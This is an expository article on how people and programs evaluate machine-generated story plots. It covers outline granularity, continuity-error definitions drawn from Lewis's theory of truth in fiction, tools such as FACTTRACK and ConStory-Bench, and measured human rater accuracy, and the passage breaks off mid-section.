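# Human evaluation of machine-generated plots: consistency, granularity and causal coherence

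## Plots, outlines and what raters are asked

Automatic story generation is the writing of stories by computer programs. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, trace it to SAGA II, a 1960 program that produced short Western plays by choosing at random among branches its makers had written. Current systems use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, had two such models write stories of up to 100,000 words, about the length of a novel.

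Language models write fluent sentences, but their plots go wrong more often. To measure how often, and to compare systems, researchers ask people to judge the stories or the outlines behind them. Raters look for events that contradict each other, events told in too much or too little detail, and outcomes that nothing earlier in the plot explains.

### Premise, outline, plot and story

A premise is the short idea a system starts from, usually one to three sentences long. In a typical premise from *DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022), a young woman who means never to marry meets a man who seems perfect for her and begins to reconsider. An outline is an ordered list, or a tree, of the events the story will contain. The finished story is the prose itself, with scenes and dialogue.

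*What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (Yang and Jin, 2024), a survey, groups outline, plot and storyline together as the list of keywords, events or sentences that forms a story's backbone. It helps to distinguish the outline, which is a document, from the plot, which is what happens and how one event leads to another, whether a reader learns of it from an outline or from three hundred pages of prose. An outline and the story written from it often have different plots.

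The Russian Formalist critics of the early twentieth century distinguished the events in the order they happen, the *fabula*, from the events as the text presents them, the *sujet*. English-speaking theorists often call these "story" and "discourse". A novel may open with a man's funeral and then go back forty years to when he was alive without contradicting itself. Anyone checking a plot therefore has to work out the order in which events happen first. Outlines make this easier because they usually list events in that order.

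### From premise to tree to prose

Most long-story systems plan before they write. *Text-to-Text Automatic Story Generation* (Ma, Susilo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers, describes expanding a high-level outline into a story as a common way to make the story coherent.

An early and much-copied version is *Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022), which was built on GPT-3. The program prompted the model to add a setting, up to three characters and a numbered outline to the premise. In the tests, the outline had three points, and the model wrote four passages of about 200 words for each point. The program built a new prompt for each passage from the relevant character descriptions, a summary of the story so far, the current outline point and the exact text of the previous passage. It ranked several candidate continuations, kept the best, and corrected details that contradicted known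 facts about a character.

A three-point outline gives little support for a long story, so the same group's next system, DOC, expanded the outline into a tree. The premise is the root, the main events are the level below it, and each event divides into sub-events down to the lowest items, the leaves. DOC expanded the tree one level at a time to a depth of three, giving each event between two and five children. In one main event of the story about the reluctant bride, the man's former girlfriend reappears and the heroine decides against marriage. DOC split this event into four: she overhears a conversation, confronts him, breaks off the relationship, and concludes that it is better to be alone. The system then wrote a passage for every leaf, and the stories averaged about 3,500 words.

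A tree also fixes each event's position in the outline. *FACTTRACK* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) assigns the complete outline the interval from 0 to 1 and divides each event's interval equally among its children. If a parent runs from *l* to *r* and has *k* children, child *i* runs from *l* + (*i* − 1)(*r* − *l*)/*k* to *l* + *i*(*r* − *l*)/*k*. For example, if there are three main events and each has three children, the third child of the second main event runs from 5/9 to 6/9. A program can therefore determine which of two events comes first, even if the model, working level by level, wrote them in a different order.

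Newer systems use the same approach at a larger scale. Wan and Chen's program writes a premise and a chapter outline, freezes the outline, and then drafts the story chapter by chapter. It uses 10 chapters for a 10,000-word story and 40 for a 100,000-word story.

### The lighthouse outline

Suppose that a system receives the premise "A lighthouse keeper must light her lamp before a storm wrecks a ship" and returns these seven steps, all invented here for illustration:

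1. Mara, a lighthouse keeper, throws the only key to the lamp room into the sea.
2. A storm nears.
3. She struggles through many hardships.
4. She lifts the kettle with her left hand and pours half a cup of tea.
5. She unlocks the lamp room with the key.
6. The harbour master, who hates her, gives her his boat.
7. The ship is saved.

Step 5 contradicts step 1, because the only key is at the bottom of the sea. This is a continuity error, a statement that conflicts with the rest of the story.

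Steps 3 and 4 have the wrong granularity, which is the amount of detail a step gives about the events it covers. Step 3 is too vague, since it names no event and may cover an hour or a week. *Improving Pacing in Long-Form Story Planning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, a fantasy story that covers a major plot point with "The characters went on an arduous journey." Step 4 is too detailed, since it specifies which hand held the kettle. Each step is faulty only relative to the steps around it, and step 4 might be just right in an outline about a tea ceremony. Building an outline as a tree does not prevent this problem. Yang and colleagues expanded every branch of DOC's outlines by the same procedure and still found some leaves too vague and others over-expanded.

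Step 6 is an unexplained consequence because the outline gives no motive for the gift. It contradicts nothing, since a man can hate someone and still help them. But a reader wants to know why he helped, and one more step, in which Mara pulls his son out of the water, would explain it.

### How a fault in the outline reaches the reader

The prose stage takes the outline as its instructions. At step 5, the program puts the text of that step into the prompt, and a model that follows the prompt writes a scene in which Mara turns the key. *STORYTELLER* (2025), which describes another plan-first system, presents it as a strength that the model "adheres strictly to the established plot nodes" in its writing stage. Following the plan more closely helps preserve a sound plot, but it also reproduces the mistakes in a faulty one more faithfully. Problems of granularity carry over into the story too.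 Wang and colleagues had the program write a passage of fixed length for every step of their outlines, so the half cup of tea would get as many words as the many hardships.

Yang and colleagues saw such damage in DOC's stories, where occasional mistakes in the outline led to "cascading errors during drafting". Gu, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite the same problem in *Planning Beyond Text* as a reason to repair the plot before writing any prose. Their system, PLOTTER, stores the plot as a graph of events joined by causal links and checks it for gaps. In one case, the hero went straight from defeat to the climax, so PLOTTER added events in which he admits his past arrogance, makes peace with his partner and finds a way to rally the crowd.

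The best measurement of the effect comes from Wang and colleagues, who built a system for steadier pacing. Raters preferred the pacing of its short outlines to that of a baseline in 61.5% of comparisons. The preference persisted but fell to 57.2% when the team turned such outlines into stories and showed raters excerpts.

Some faults in an outline do not carry over to the story. Yang and colleagues asked annotators whether the event in each leaf of DOC's outlines took place in the matching passage of the story or in the passages next to it, and it did for only 58.5% of leaves. That figure is for 2022 models. A drafting model may also repair a plot unprompted, for instance by adding a reason for the harbour master's change of heart.

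Drafting also adds faults of its own. *MUSE* (2026), on a system that applies story theory to each stage of writing, describes how a consequence can be lost between two fluent scenes because the plan for the second scene omits it. Wan and Chen compared two ways of remembering earlier chapters, a summary that the model rewrites after each chapter and a structured record that it updates. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a target of 100,000 words, a second model acting as judge flagged 11.8 contradictions per 10,000 words for the summary and 7.2 for the record. Both methods used the same frozen outlines, so the outlines cannot explain the difference.

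A good outline score is therefore weak evidence about the story, and vice versa. Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, ranked seven systems by their outlines and again by their prose. The two rankings correlated at roughly 0.45 to 0.58, where 1 means the same order. The study was small, with only six texts on the prose side and one model as both writer and judge, and its systems drew their outlines from existing texts instead of premises. But Gu and colleagues' results also suggest this. With GPT-4.1 writing and judging, PLOTTER's storylines beat those of a simple plan-then-write method on narrative quality in 94% of comparisons, but its full scripts won only 72%. Against DOC, PLOTTER's lead grew from 62% of storylines to 92% of scripts.

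### Why a reference text cannot score a plot

The easiest way to score machine-generated text is to compare it with text a person wrote for the same input. BLEU, which is widely used in machine translation, counts the runs of up to four words that the two texts share. ROUGE, another common measure, also rewards shared wording.

Comparing output with a reference text works tolerably for translation, where good translations of the same sentence tend to be similar, but good stories on the same premise may be nothing alike. *OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) discusses this as the "one-to-many" issue. *Predicting Generated Story Quality with Quantitative Measures* (Purdy, Wang and colleagues, 2018) points out that BLEU presupposes a correct answer known in advance, and so gives no credit to a story that is good and new. If the reference story for the lighthouse premise has Mara light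 a bonfire on the cliff, a flawless story about the lamp room will score badly.

A broken plot, meanwhile, can score well. In a sound version, Mara unlocks the lamp room, lights the lamp and finally throws the key into the sea. Moving the last sentence to the front leaves almost every run of words intact, so the score hardly changes, but Mara now unlocks the room with a key she has already thrown away.

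Automatic metrics correlate poorly with human ratings of stories. *UNION* (2020) reports a correlation between BLEU and human ratings of 0.03 for five-sentence everyday stories and 0.12 for longer ones written to prompts. A measure that compares meanings instead of exact words reached about 0.15 and 0.16. To find out what the metrics of the time missed, Guan and colleagues then took stories by human writers and introduced one kind of flaw at a time, such as a repeated sentence or a cause swapped with its effect. Most metrics detected repetition and words that did not belong, but failed to detect plot faults, namely inconsistency and events in the wrong order.

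Yang and Jin report that metrics trained on human ratings do better. They also suggest that for longer stories, a reference may be more useful for matching plots than for judging the entire text. Even then, the comparison measures how close a plot comes to a known one, not whether a new plot is coherent.

Yang and colleagues imposed no rules on Re3's output, because a "story" is hard to define by rule, and relied on human ratings instead. *Open-world Story Generation with Structured Knowledge Enhancement* (2022), a survey, calls human judges indispensable despite their cost. Many recent studies, including Wan and Chen's, use a language model as the judge, but they still have to show that its judgments resemble a person's.

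*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an analysis of 284 papers that used human evaluation of long generated texts, found that story researchers very often ask raters about coherence, but the full set of qualities they ask about differs widely from study to study.

Raters read one or more outlines or passages and answer fixed questions about them by giving a score, choosing the better of two or marking faulty parts. In the DOC study, Yang and colleagues showed raters two passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words side by side and asked which had the more coherent plot, with "both" and "neither" as possible answers. Wang and colleagues showed raters only the leaves of two outline trees, as plain lists. The raters chose the list with the more consistent pacing and marked any step that stood out as too vague or too detailed.

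## Consistency: what counts as a plot hole

In step 5 of the lighthouse outline, Mara unlocks a door with a key that lies at the bottom of the sea. Readers see a contradiction because they infer that she does not have the key, which is not stated in any other step. A definition of a continuity error has to explain how readers make that inference.

### A statement against the rest of the story

Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, start with a definition that uses only what a story states. They treat a story *f* as a set *F* of propositions that are true in its world, for example that Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street. A proposition *φ* is a continuity error if all the others together imply that it is false:

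isTrue(*f*, *F* ∖ {*φ*}) ⟹ isTrue(*f*, ¬*φ*)

Here *F* ∖ {*φ*} means every proposition except *φ*, and ¬*φ* means "not *φ*". To test a step, a rater sets it aside, reads the rest and asks whether that rules the step out.

By this first definition, step 5 is not an error. In the outline, the only key goes into the sea, but no step establishes that it stays there, so it is logically possible that Mara dived in and fetched it. Step 5 would be an error if another step specified that the lamp room stayed locked all night.

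The definition also leaves open which of two clashing statements is wrong. If a story contains both *p* and not-*p*, each contradicts the other, so both qualify. Researchers settle the matter by convention. Sclar and colleagues made their test stories by taking a fact from the first act and rewriting the later acts as if it were false, so the error they look for is always in the later passage. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which counts inconsistencies in long machine-written stories, also treats the earlier statement as true. An editor might change the earlier passage instead, since it is easier to have Mara throw away a spare key than to rewrite the lighting of the lamp.

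Classical logic creates another problem, because a set of statements that contradicts itself implies everything. Suppose a story contains *p* and not-*p*, and a rater tests an unrelated statement, "a storm nears". The rest of the story still contains the contradiction, so it implies that no storm nears, and the storm counts as an error too. A single contradiction would therefore make every sentence in the story an error. Sclar and colleagues accept that this is too harsh for accidental slips, but leave the remedy to philosophers. A simple remedy is to ask whether some *consistent* part of the remaining story implies the statement's negation. No consistent part of the lighthouse outline rules out a storm, so the storm would not count as an error.

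### What readers bring to the story

To flag step 5, the test needs the fact that keys thrown into the sea stay there, which no outline would state. Sclar and colleagues' second definition adds beliefs of this sort. It cannot add all of them, because then every dragon and talking wolf would count as an error.

They take their rule for choosing from the philosopher David Lewis's *Truth in fiction* (1978). Lewis considers the possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been, in which someone tells the story as known fact. A claim is true in the story if it is true in the ones that differ least from the real world, or from the world as the story's community of origin believes it to be. For example, Conan Doyle never says in the Holmes stories whether Baker Street is nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo. In some possible worlds Holmes exists and London has a different layout,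 but those worlds differ from the real one more than the stories require. So in the stories, as in the real London, Baker Street is nearer to Paddington.

Let *B* be the set of propositions a reader believes, and *W*ᵦ the world as that reader believes it to be. For any belief *p*, compare the world closest to *W*ᵦ in which the story and *p* are both true with the closest one in which the story is true and *p* is false. If *d* is the distance from *W*ᵦ, the beliefs that carry over into the story are

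TF(*F*) = { *p* ∈ *B* : *d*(*F* and *p*) < *d*(*F* and ¬*p*) }

and *φ* is a continuity error if the other propositions and the beliefs that carry over together imply its negation:

isTrue(*f*, *F* ∖ {*φ*}) ∧ isTrue(*f*, TF(*F* ∖ {*φ*})) ⟹ isTrue(*f*, ¬*φ*)

The rater removes *φ* before selecting the beliefs. If step 5 were kept, it could wrongly pass as consistent, because in the nearest worlds where Mara unlocks the door with the key, the key has somehow come back. Without step 5, the key stays on the seabed in the nearest worlds. The belief that lost keys stay lost therefore carries over and rules out step 5, so step 5 is an error. If the outline had opened by saying that by dusk the sea at this village returns whatever people throw into it, the belief would not carry over and step 5 would be sound.

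Step 6, the harbour master's unexplained gift of his boat, passes even this stricter test, because readers believe that people rarely help those they hate, but not that they never do.

The second definition depends on beliefs, so it matters whose beliefs are used. In one Holmes story, the detective concludes that a venomous snake climbed a bell rope. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) relates that the snake was a Russell's viper, which is not a constrictor and could not have climbed the rope. Holmes's solution is therefore wrong on the zoological facts, but readers who believe that any snake can climb a rope will see no problem. Lewis saw another way to resolve the error, since the story never quite says that Holmes was right.

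Sclar and colleagues judge consistency against the beliefs of the reader, or of a community of readers. That suits machine-written stories, which have no obvious community of origin, but it means that what counts as an error depends on the audience. In the film *Titanic*, Jack talks about fishing at Lake Wissota, a man-made lake created in 1917, five years after the ship sank. The line is an error only for viewers who know this.

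Beliefs about how people behave also change. In *Cheap Plot Tricks, Plot Holes, and Narrative Design*, the literary scholar Marie-Laure Ryan (2009) describes a dispute over the French novel *La Princesse de Clèves*. In 1678 a periodical asked its readers about the princess's confession to her husband that she loves another man. Most replied that no woman in her right mind would confess this. Ryan thinks modern readers accept the confession but balk at the coincidence that the man she loves is hiding within earshot.

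### Five kinds of plot hole

In everyday use, "plot hole" covers more than contradictions. Sclar and colleagues list five kinds.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity error | A statement conflicts with an established fact | Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one place and his leg in another |
| Out-of-character act | A character acts against established motives | A hungry wolf meets Little Red Riding Hood and does not eat her |
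| Factual error | The story gets the real world wrong | Jack fishes in a lake that does not exist yet |
| Impossible event | Something happens that science or logic forbids | In *The Dark Knight Rises*, police officers trapped underground for months walk out clean-shaven |
| Unresolved storyline | The story drops a thread | In *Game of Thrones*, the mysterious Quaithe makes prophecies that never play out |

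They treat out-of-character acts and impossible events as continuity errors, because each contradicts something the story has established about a person or a setting. Factual errors also fit the second definition, as the Lake Wissota example shows. Unresolved storylines, such as Quaithe's prophecies, fit neither definition. They contradict nothing, and because the problem is an event that never happens, a rater has no statement to set aside and test. Raters who look only for contradictions will miss abandoned storylines, even if they read carefully.

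### Harmless and unbridgeable holes

Ryan defines a plot hole as an inadvertent inconsistency in a story's logic or motivation, and distinguishes "relatively harmless" holes from "truly unbridgeable" ones.

Ryan's harmless example is *Citizen Kane*. Reporters spend the film trying to discover what Kane meant by his dying word, "Rosebud", but Kane dies alone, so nobody could have heard it. (This is a continuity error only by the second definition, since the film never states that a man who dies alone goes unheard.) Ryan points out that a small change would fix it. A servant could have heard the word, and Kane could have died alone some hours later. The plot also depends on only one of the two conflicting facts, since "Rosebud" prompts the investigation while the solitary death only adds a comment on Kane's life.

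Watson's wound matters even less to the plot. A man can be wounded in both the shoulder and the leg, so the two passages conflict only because the stories make clear that Watson had one wound. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, used the case to work out what is true in a story that contradicts itself. He divides the story into consistent fragments, here one with the shoulder wound and one with the leg wound. His earlier proposal was that a claim is true in the story if it is true in every fragment, which gives Watson a wound but no definite place for it. Lewis came to object that this discards things the text says outright, and preferred to count a claim as true if it is true in at least one fragment. It is then true that Watson was wounded in the shoulder and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not true that he was wounded in both, because no fragment contains both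 wounds.

A rater has to do something similar when two passages contradict each other, keeping both in mind, marking the contradiction, and still judging the rest of the story on its merits. Philosophers have other ways to handle such contradictions. Badura and Berto, in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, extend Lewis's account to include impossible worlds as well as possible ones.

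Ryan's unbridgeable holes come from decisions that defy common sense. In "Little Red Riding Hood", the hungry wolf meets the girl in the forest, learns where she is going, runs ahead, eats the grandmother and waits in the bed. Ryan asks why he did not eat the girl at once, before another wolf could. She answers that the storyteller wanted the bedroom scene and worked backwards from it. Adding a servant at the door would fix the hole in *Citizen Kane*, but the storyteller cannot simply remove the wolf's delay, because the bedroom scene depends on it.

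It is hard to say whether the wolf's delay is a continuity error even by the second definition. Readers believe that hungry wolves eat what they catch, but this wolf talks and impersonates an old woman, so it is unclear how much he should behave like an ordinary wolf. Whether there is a plot hole also depends on the version. In Charles Perrault's 1697 version, the wolf holds back because woodcutters are nearby, and in the Brothers Grimm's, he schemes to eat both the girl and her grandmother. Ryan's summary includes neither motive.

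Raters who work from outlines face the same difficulty, because an outline is a kind of summary. Sclar and colleagues had language models summarise fairy tales and found that the summaries often left out events that later ones depended on. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the waking, so in its summary the sleeping dragon chases the prince. A rater who sees only the outline cannot tell whether the plot has a hole or the outline has skipped a step that the finished story would contain.

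### The ConStory-Bench taxonomy

Li and colleagues use a finer classification for ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts, each for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A model judge checks each story, quotes the passages that contain errors and assigns each error to one of 19 subtypes in five categories.

| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot logic | Conflicting dates or seasons; conflicting durations; one person or object in two places at once; effects without causes; effects that break the story's own logic; abandoned plot elements |
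| Characterization | Lost or invented memories; knowledge a character could not have; unexplained swings in skill; abilities a character forgets to use |
| World-building and setting | Breaches of the world's basic rules; breaches of its social norms that nobody reacts to; shifting geography |
| Factual and detail consistency | Changes of appearance; confused names; numbers that do not match |
| Narrative and style | Unjustified shifts of viewpoint; unjustified shifts of tone; unjustified shifts of writing style |

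Most of these are contradictions in Sclar and colleagues' sense. The style category does not concern plot, since a pratfall at a funeral may spoil the mood without contradicting anything in the story.

Two subtypes under "timeline and plot logic" are more relevant here. An "effect without a cause" is a major outcome, skill or object that appears without any preparation, and an "abandoned plot element" is a mystery, goal or conflict that the story introduces and then drops. Li and colleagues count both as consistency errors, although neither needs to contradict anything. The harbour master's gift would therefore lower a story's consistency score on ConStory-Bench, but it is not an error under either of Sclar and colleagues' definitions.

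This makes the category scores hard to interpret. GPT-4o's stories had 0.71 errors per 10,000 words, of which 0.44 fell under timeline and plot logic. Readers cannot tell from that figure alone whether the model confused its dates or left out causes, and the two problems need different remedies. The detection method is also better suited to contradictions than to missing causes, because the judge compares passages in pairs and decides whether each pair conflicts, and a missing cause has no second passage to quote. Li and colleagues' report format allows for this by making the second quotation optional.

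Their subtypes also differ in how far apart the contradictory passages are. The two passages in a geographical contradiction were on average 31% of the story's length apart, compared with under 5% for a confusion of viewpoint. In a 9,000-word story, 31% is about 2,800 words, so a rater who reads a 1,000-word excerpt will often see both passages in a confusion of viewpoint but seldom both in a geographical contradiction.

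### Telling change from contradiction

"Mara has the key" and "Mara does not have the key" are both true in the lighthouse outline, one before step 1 and the other after it. Plots consist of such changes, so a checker that ignored time would report an error at almost every event. Lyu and colleagues' FACTTRACK, which places each event on a timeline from 0 to 1, also records when each fact holds.

A language model first breaks every event into *pre-facts*, which are true before it, and *post-facts*, which are true after it. A fact that stays true throughout counts as both. For the event "After buying the book, Eva leaves the store," the pre-facts are that Eva is in the store and does not own the book, and the post-facts are that she is no longer in the store and does own it. If an event runs from *l* to *r*, the program assumes at first that its pre-facts hold at all times up to *l* and its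 post-facts from *r* on.

When two post-facts conflict, the program treats the conflict as a change in the world. If "Eva is in the store" holds from 4/9 onwards and "Eva left the store" holds from 5/9, the program ends the first fact at 5/9 and reports no error. It trims conflicting pre-facts in the same way, working backwards in time.

A conflict between a post-fact of an earlier event and a pre-fact of a later one is more serious. The story has left the world in one state and then carried on as if it were in another. If the pre-fact holds from *l*₁ to *r*₁ and the post-fact from *l*₂ to *r*₂, the program reports a contradiction when

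*l*₁ ≤ *l*₂ ≤ *r*₁ ≤ *r*₂

The later event's pre-fact must already hold when the earlier event ends, and the earlier event's post-fact must still hold when the later event begins.

The seven steps of the lighthouse outline divide the timeline into sevenths. Step 1 ends at 1/7, and its post-fact "Mara does not have the key" holds from then on. Step 5 begins at 4/7, and its pre-fact "Mara has the key" holds up to that point. The pre-fact therefore runs from *l*₁ = minus infinity to *r*₁ = 4/7, and the post-fact from *l*₂ = 1/7 to *r*₂ = infinity. The condition is met, so the program reports an error.

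Suppose the vague step 3 is replaced with "A fisherman finds the key in his net and returns it to Mara." This step ends at 3/7, and its post-fact is that Mara has the key. That conflicts with step 1's post-fact, "Mara does not have the key," so the program ends the older fact at 3/7. The older fact no longer holds when step 5 begins at 4/7, so the program reports nothing.

All this depends on recognising when two facts conflict. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model to do this, using 18,702 pairs of facts labelled by GPT-4. Measured against GPT-4's labels, 60% of the conflicts the model reported were correct (precision), and it found 60% of all the conflicts (recall).

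Lyu and colleagues first tried to evaluate the whole system with human annotators, who were paid $15 an hour and had half an hour per outline. The annotators had trouble with the question format and too little time to find everything, and some cheated by using GPT-4. The team then had GPT-4 score pairs of events on a scale from 1 to 5, using 90 outlines of 39 events each. When GPT-4 was shown the full outline, the pairs that FACTTRACK flagged when running on GPT-4 averaged 3.13, pairs that GPT-4 had picked out by reading the outline directly averaged 2.86, and random pairs averaged 1.62.

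These scores are weaker evidence than they look, partly because GPT-4 rated "redundancy and factual inconsistency" as a single quality, so two events that only repeat each other could score highly. The 3.13 also covers only the 300 pairs the program was most confident about. It flagged 8,883 pairs in total, about 99 per outline, whereas Lyu and colleagues expected each outline to contain three to five clear contradictions and several dozen partial ones. They also made a rough estimate for the top 300, counting scores of 4 and 5 as real contradictions and assuming five contradictions per outline. It gives FACTTRACK a precision of 41% and a recall of 27%, against 15% and 10% for GPT-4 reading directly.

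The test also showed little benefit from tracking time. When Lyu and colleagues removed that part of the system and treated every fact as valid by default, the average score fell only from 2.39 to 2.36. Breaking events into separate facts seems to have helped more.

FACTTRACK did better on ContraDoc, a collection of documents for testing whether a program can detect self-contradiction. When prompted directly, GPT-4o-mini flagged only 6% of the contradictory documents, though 89% of the documents it flagged were contradictory. With FACTTRACK, the same model flagged 63% of the contradictory documents, but only 53% of those it flagged were contradictory. The method assumes that the text tells events in the order they happen, and Lyu and colleagues leave flashbacks to future work.

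### Liars, genres and twists

A statement in a story isn't necessarily true in that story. If a suspect tells the police that he spent the night at home, the reader knows only that he said so. Sclar and colleagues found that language models from 2024 often missed this distinction and reported a continuity error when a character was bluffing or pretending to be kind. Similarly, the butler in Citizen Kane says late in the film that he heard Kane's last word. If true, his claim would close the plot hole, but he makes it while trying to sell what he knows for a thousand dollars.

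With an unreliable narrator, the doubt extends to the whole text. Lewis discusses a song in which a stockman called Ugly Dave boasts of his riding, branding and shearing until he is "duke of every blasted thing". Lewis argues that, in the song, Dave is telling a pack of lies. The singer pretends to be Dave, who pretends to tell the truth. Lewis admits that he cannot explain how this differs from pretending to be a Dave who really does tell the truth, although listeners notice the difference at once. A rater likewise has to judge whether a narrator is telling the truth before deciding which of the narrator's statements belong in *F*.

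Genre affects what needs explaining. In *Othello* and Racine's *Phèdre*, a man believes a slander without investigating it. Ryan describes this as a convention of the drama of the time, which the audience accepts for the sake of the plot without concluding that he is a fool. She considers it a borderline plot hole because it still leaves a gap in his motives. Similarly, fairy-tale characters are not surprised by a talking horse. When Sclar and colleagues had models retell fairy tales in modern settings, one retelling kept the talking horse and nobody reacted to it. They counted this as an error because talking horses did not belong in the new setting.

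They also checked whether the plot holes that models reported in the unaltered stories were real. Human annotators accepted 8 of 37 errors reported by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3 of 37 reported by GPT-4o. Most of the reports were false alarms, but a few stories did contain plot holes, and the team removed those stories from the test.

Some breaks in logic are deliberate. Kafka's "Metamorphosis" never explains how a man became an insect, but its world is otherwise consistent. Ryan compares such a story to a Swiss cheese, whose holes have clear edges, and a story with plot holes to a wormy apple, which a reader may bite into without noticing the worms. By her definition, a plot hole must be inadvertent. One can sometimes ask a human author whether a break was intended, but raters of a machine-written story have to judge by whether the story presents the oddity as strange or continues as if nothing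 had happened.

Twists are harder to judge because the explanation comes late. Suppose the lighthouse outline had an eighth step, in which Mara admits that the tide washed the key back onto the rocks and she picked it up that evening. Step 1 remains true, and step 5 stops being an error because the reader had only assumed that the key stayed in the sea. If she admits instead that she threw away a copy, the reader has to reinterpret step 1, which called it the only key. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker, which labels content as either consistent or contradictory, cannot distinguish surprise endings and strategically delayed information from mistakes. A human rater who has the whole story can make that distinction, but one who has only the first seven steps cannot know that an eighth will explain the key.

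## How many inconsistencies human readers find

If a rater sees steps 1 and 5 of the lighthouse outline side by side and has to say whether they conflict, they are confirming an error that someone else has pointed out. A rater who gets all seven steps and has to say whether anything is wrong must find the error unaided.

In a plot of seven steps, finding an inconsistency is not much harder than confirming one. But *n* statements form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs that could contradict each other grows roughly with the square of the length. Seven steps make 21 pairs, a very short story of 40 sentences makes 780, and a story of 150 sentences makes 11,175. No reader compares them all. People notice a contradiction only if they remember the earlier fact when they reach the later one.

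### Confirming an error

*Finding Flawed Fictions*, by Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, tests whether language models can detect plot holes. To create stories with one known error each, they took fairy tales, myths and other short fiction from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and altered them step by step.

GPT-4o first divided a story into three acts and listed the facts that act one establishes about the characters and the setting. It scored each fact from 1 to 4 for its importance to the later plot. The program kept only the facts in the middle of the scale, because negating a trivial fact changes nothing and negating a central one ruins the story. GPT-4-turbo then rewrote the whole story as if one of the remaining facts were false. The program joined the original act one to the rewritten acts two and three, so that the story establishes the fact and later contradicts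 it.

In one Irish tale, some girls give the narrator supper and go out, and he does not see them again. In the altered version, they are standing nearby when two men carry in a corpse. In another story, refugees are on a road on a late October afternoon at the start, and later they plod through morning mist under blooming branches.

The rewriting does not always produce a contradiction, because the new version may still be compatible with the old fact. GPT-4o therefore checked the changed lines five times, and the team kept a story only if the model flagged a contradiction at least four times. The team then hired 19 annotators to check the remaining stories, at $12 an hour plus bonuses, through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Applicants had to pass a trial in which ChatGPT got half the cases wrong, which helped to expose anyone pasting the stories into a chatbot.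 At least three annotators read each story together with the proposed error and a model's explanation of it, and the majority decided. Each case took about five minutes.

The annotators accepted 207 of roughly 300 cases, about 70%. The rejected 30% had already passed GPT-4o's screening, so even when a program plants a contradiction and a model approves it, quite often most readers do not recognise it. The true share of bad cases may be higher, since annotators who have just read a confident explanation of an error may be inclined to agree with it.

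Ahuja and colleagues needed an equal number of sound stories to compare with the 207 flawed ones. They considered using sound stories that a model had also rewritten, because a language model might recognise an unaltered story from its training data and classify it as sound. But they had no proposed errors for annotators to confirm in the rewritten stories, so someone would have had to search each story for any error at all. They judged this too demanding and kept the unaltered originals.

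### Finding an error unaided

Ahuja and colleagues had nine undergraduates majoring in English search 50 of the stories for inconsistencies, and collected three responses to each story. Stories in the full set average about 730 words. The students received $5 a story for an estimated 15 minutes' work, plus a 30% bonus if they got more than 70% of the answers right.

The students' accuracy was 0.76, their precision 0.84 and their recall 0.64. At these rates, if half of 100 stories were flawed, the students would correctly report an error in 32 stories, wrongly report one in 6 and miss the other 18 flawed stories. A report from one of these readers is therefore good evidence of an error, but the lack of a report is much weaker evidence that a story is sound. Ahuja and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to overlooked details, which they explain by limited working memory. Faulty reasoning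 about a passage was rare.

The students scored 0.68 on a stricter measure that also required them to point to the right sentences. In the imagined 100 stories, 44 of the 68 successes would be sound stories, which have no error to point to. The other 24 would be stories in which the reader located the planted error, out of 50 flawed stories. In about 8 more, the reader would correctly answer "yes" but point to the wrong sentences. Readers therefore located only about half of the planted errors, even with short texts, a bonus for accuracy and a quarter of an hour per story.

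The precision of 0.84 also depends on half the stories being flawed. The students raised false alarms on about 12% of the stories without errors. If only 10 stories in 100 had an error, readers with the same detection and false-alarm rates would find 6 of them and raise about 11 false alarms, so most of their reports would be wrong.

Several readers together miss fewer errors than one reader does. If a single reader's recall is 0.64 and readers miss errors independently, the chance that three readers all miss a given error is 0.36³, or about 5%. In practice, some errors are harder to spot than others and all three readers will miss them, so together they will find fewer than 95%. Counting every error that any reader reports also combines their false alarms, unless someone then confirms each report.

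When Ahuja and colleagues tested language models in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students' accuracy of 0.76, but it caught more of the flawed stories (83%) and raised more false alarms, with only 73% of its reports correct. OpenAI's o1 was more cautious than the students, with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.42 at its medium setting. On a second set of stories averaging 2,700 words, the best model reached an accuracy of 0.61, where guessing gives 0.50. They give no human score for that set. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

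*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025) uses the stories for training as well as testing. It trains a model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the model's yes-or-no answer about a plot hole is correct and 0 otherwise. To reduce the computation needed for reasoning, the method lets the model replace some of its written reasoning with numerical vectors that are never turned into words. Across plot-hole detection and planning the next chapter of a book, it kept 69–96% of the improvement from ordinary reinforcement learning and shortened the final reasoning by 77–92%. However, the reward does not depend on where the model thinks the error is. This matters because about a quarter of the students' correct "yes" answers came with the wrong sentences.

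### The ConStory-Bench test

Human readers did far worse in the test that Li and colleagues ran to validate ConStory-Bench's automatic checker. They had a language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 in each of the benchmark's five categories. Two professional web novelists studied the categories, and then each read all the stories. For every error they found, they copied out the two conflicting passages, named the category and subtype, and explained the problem.

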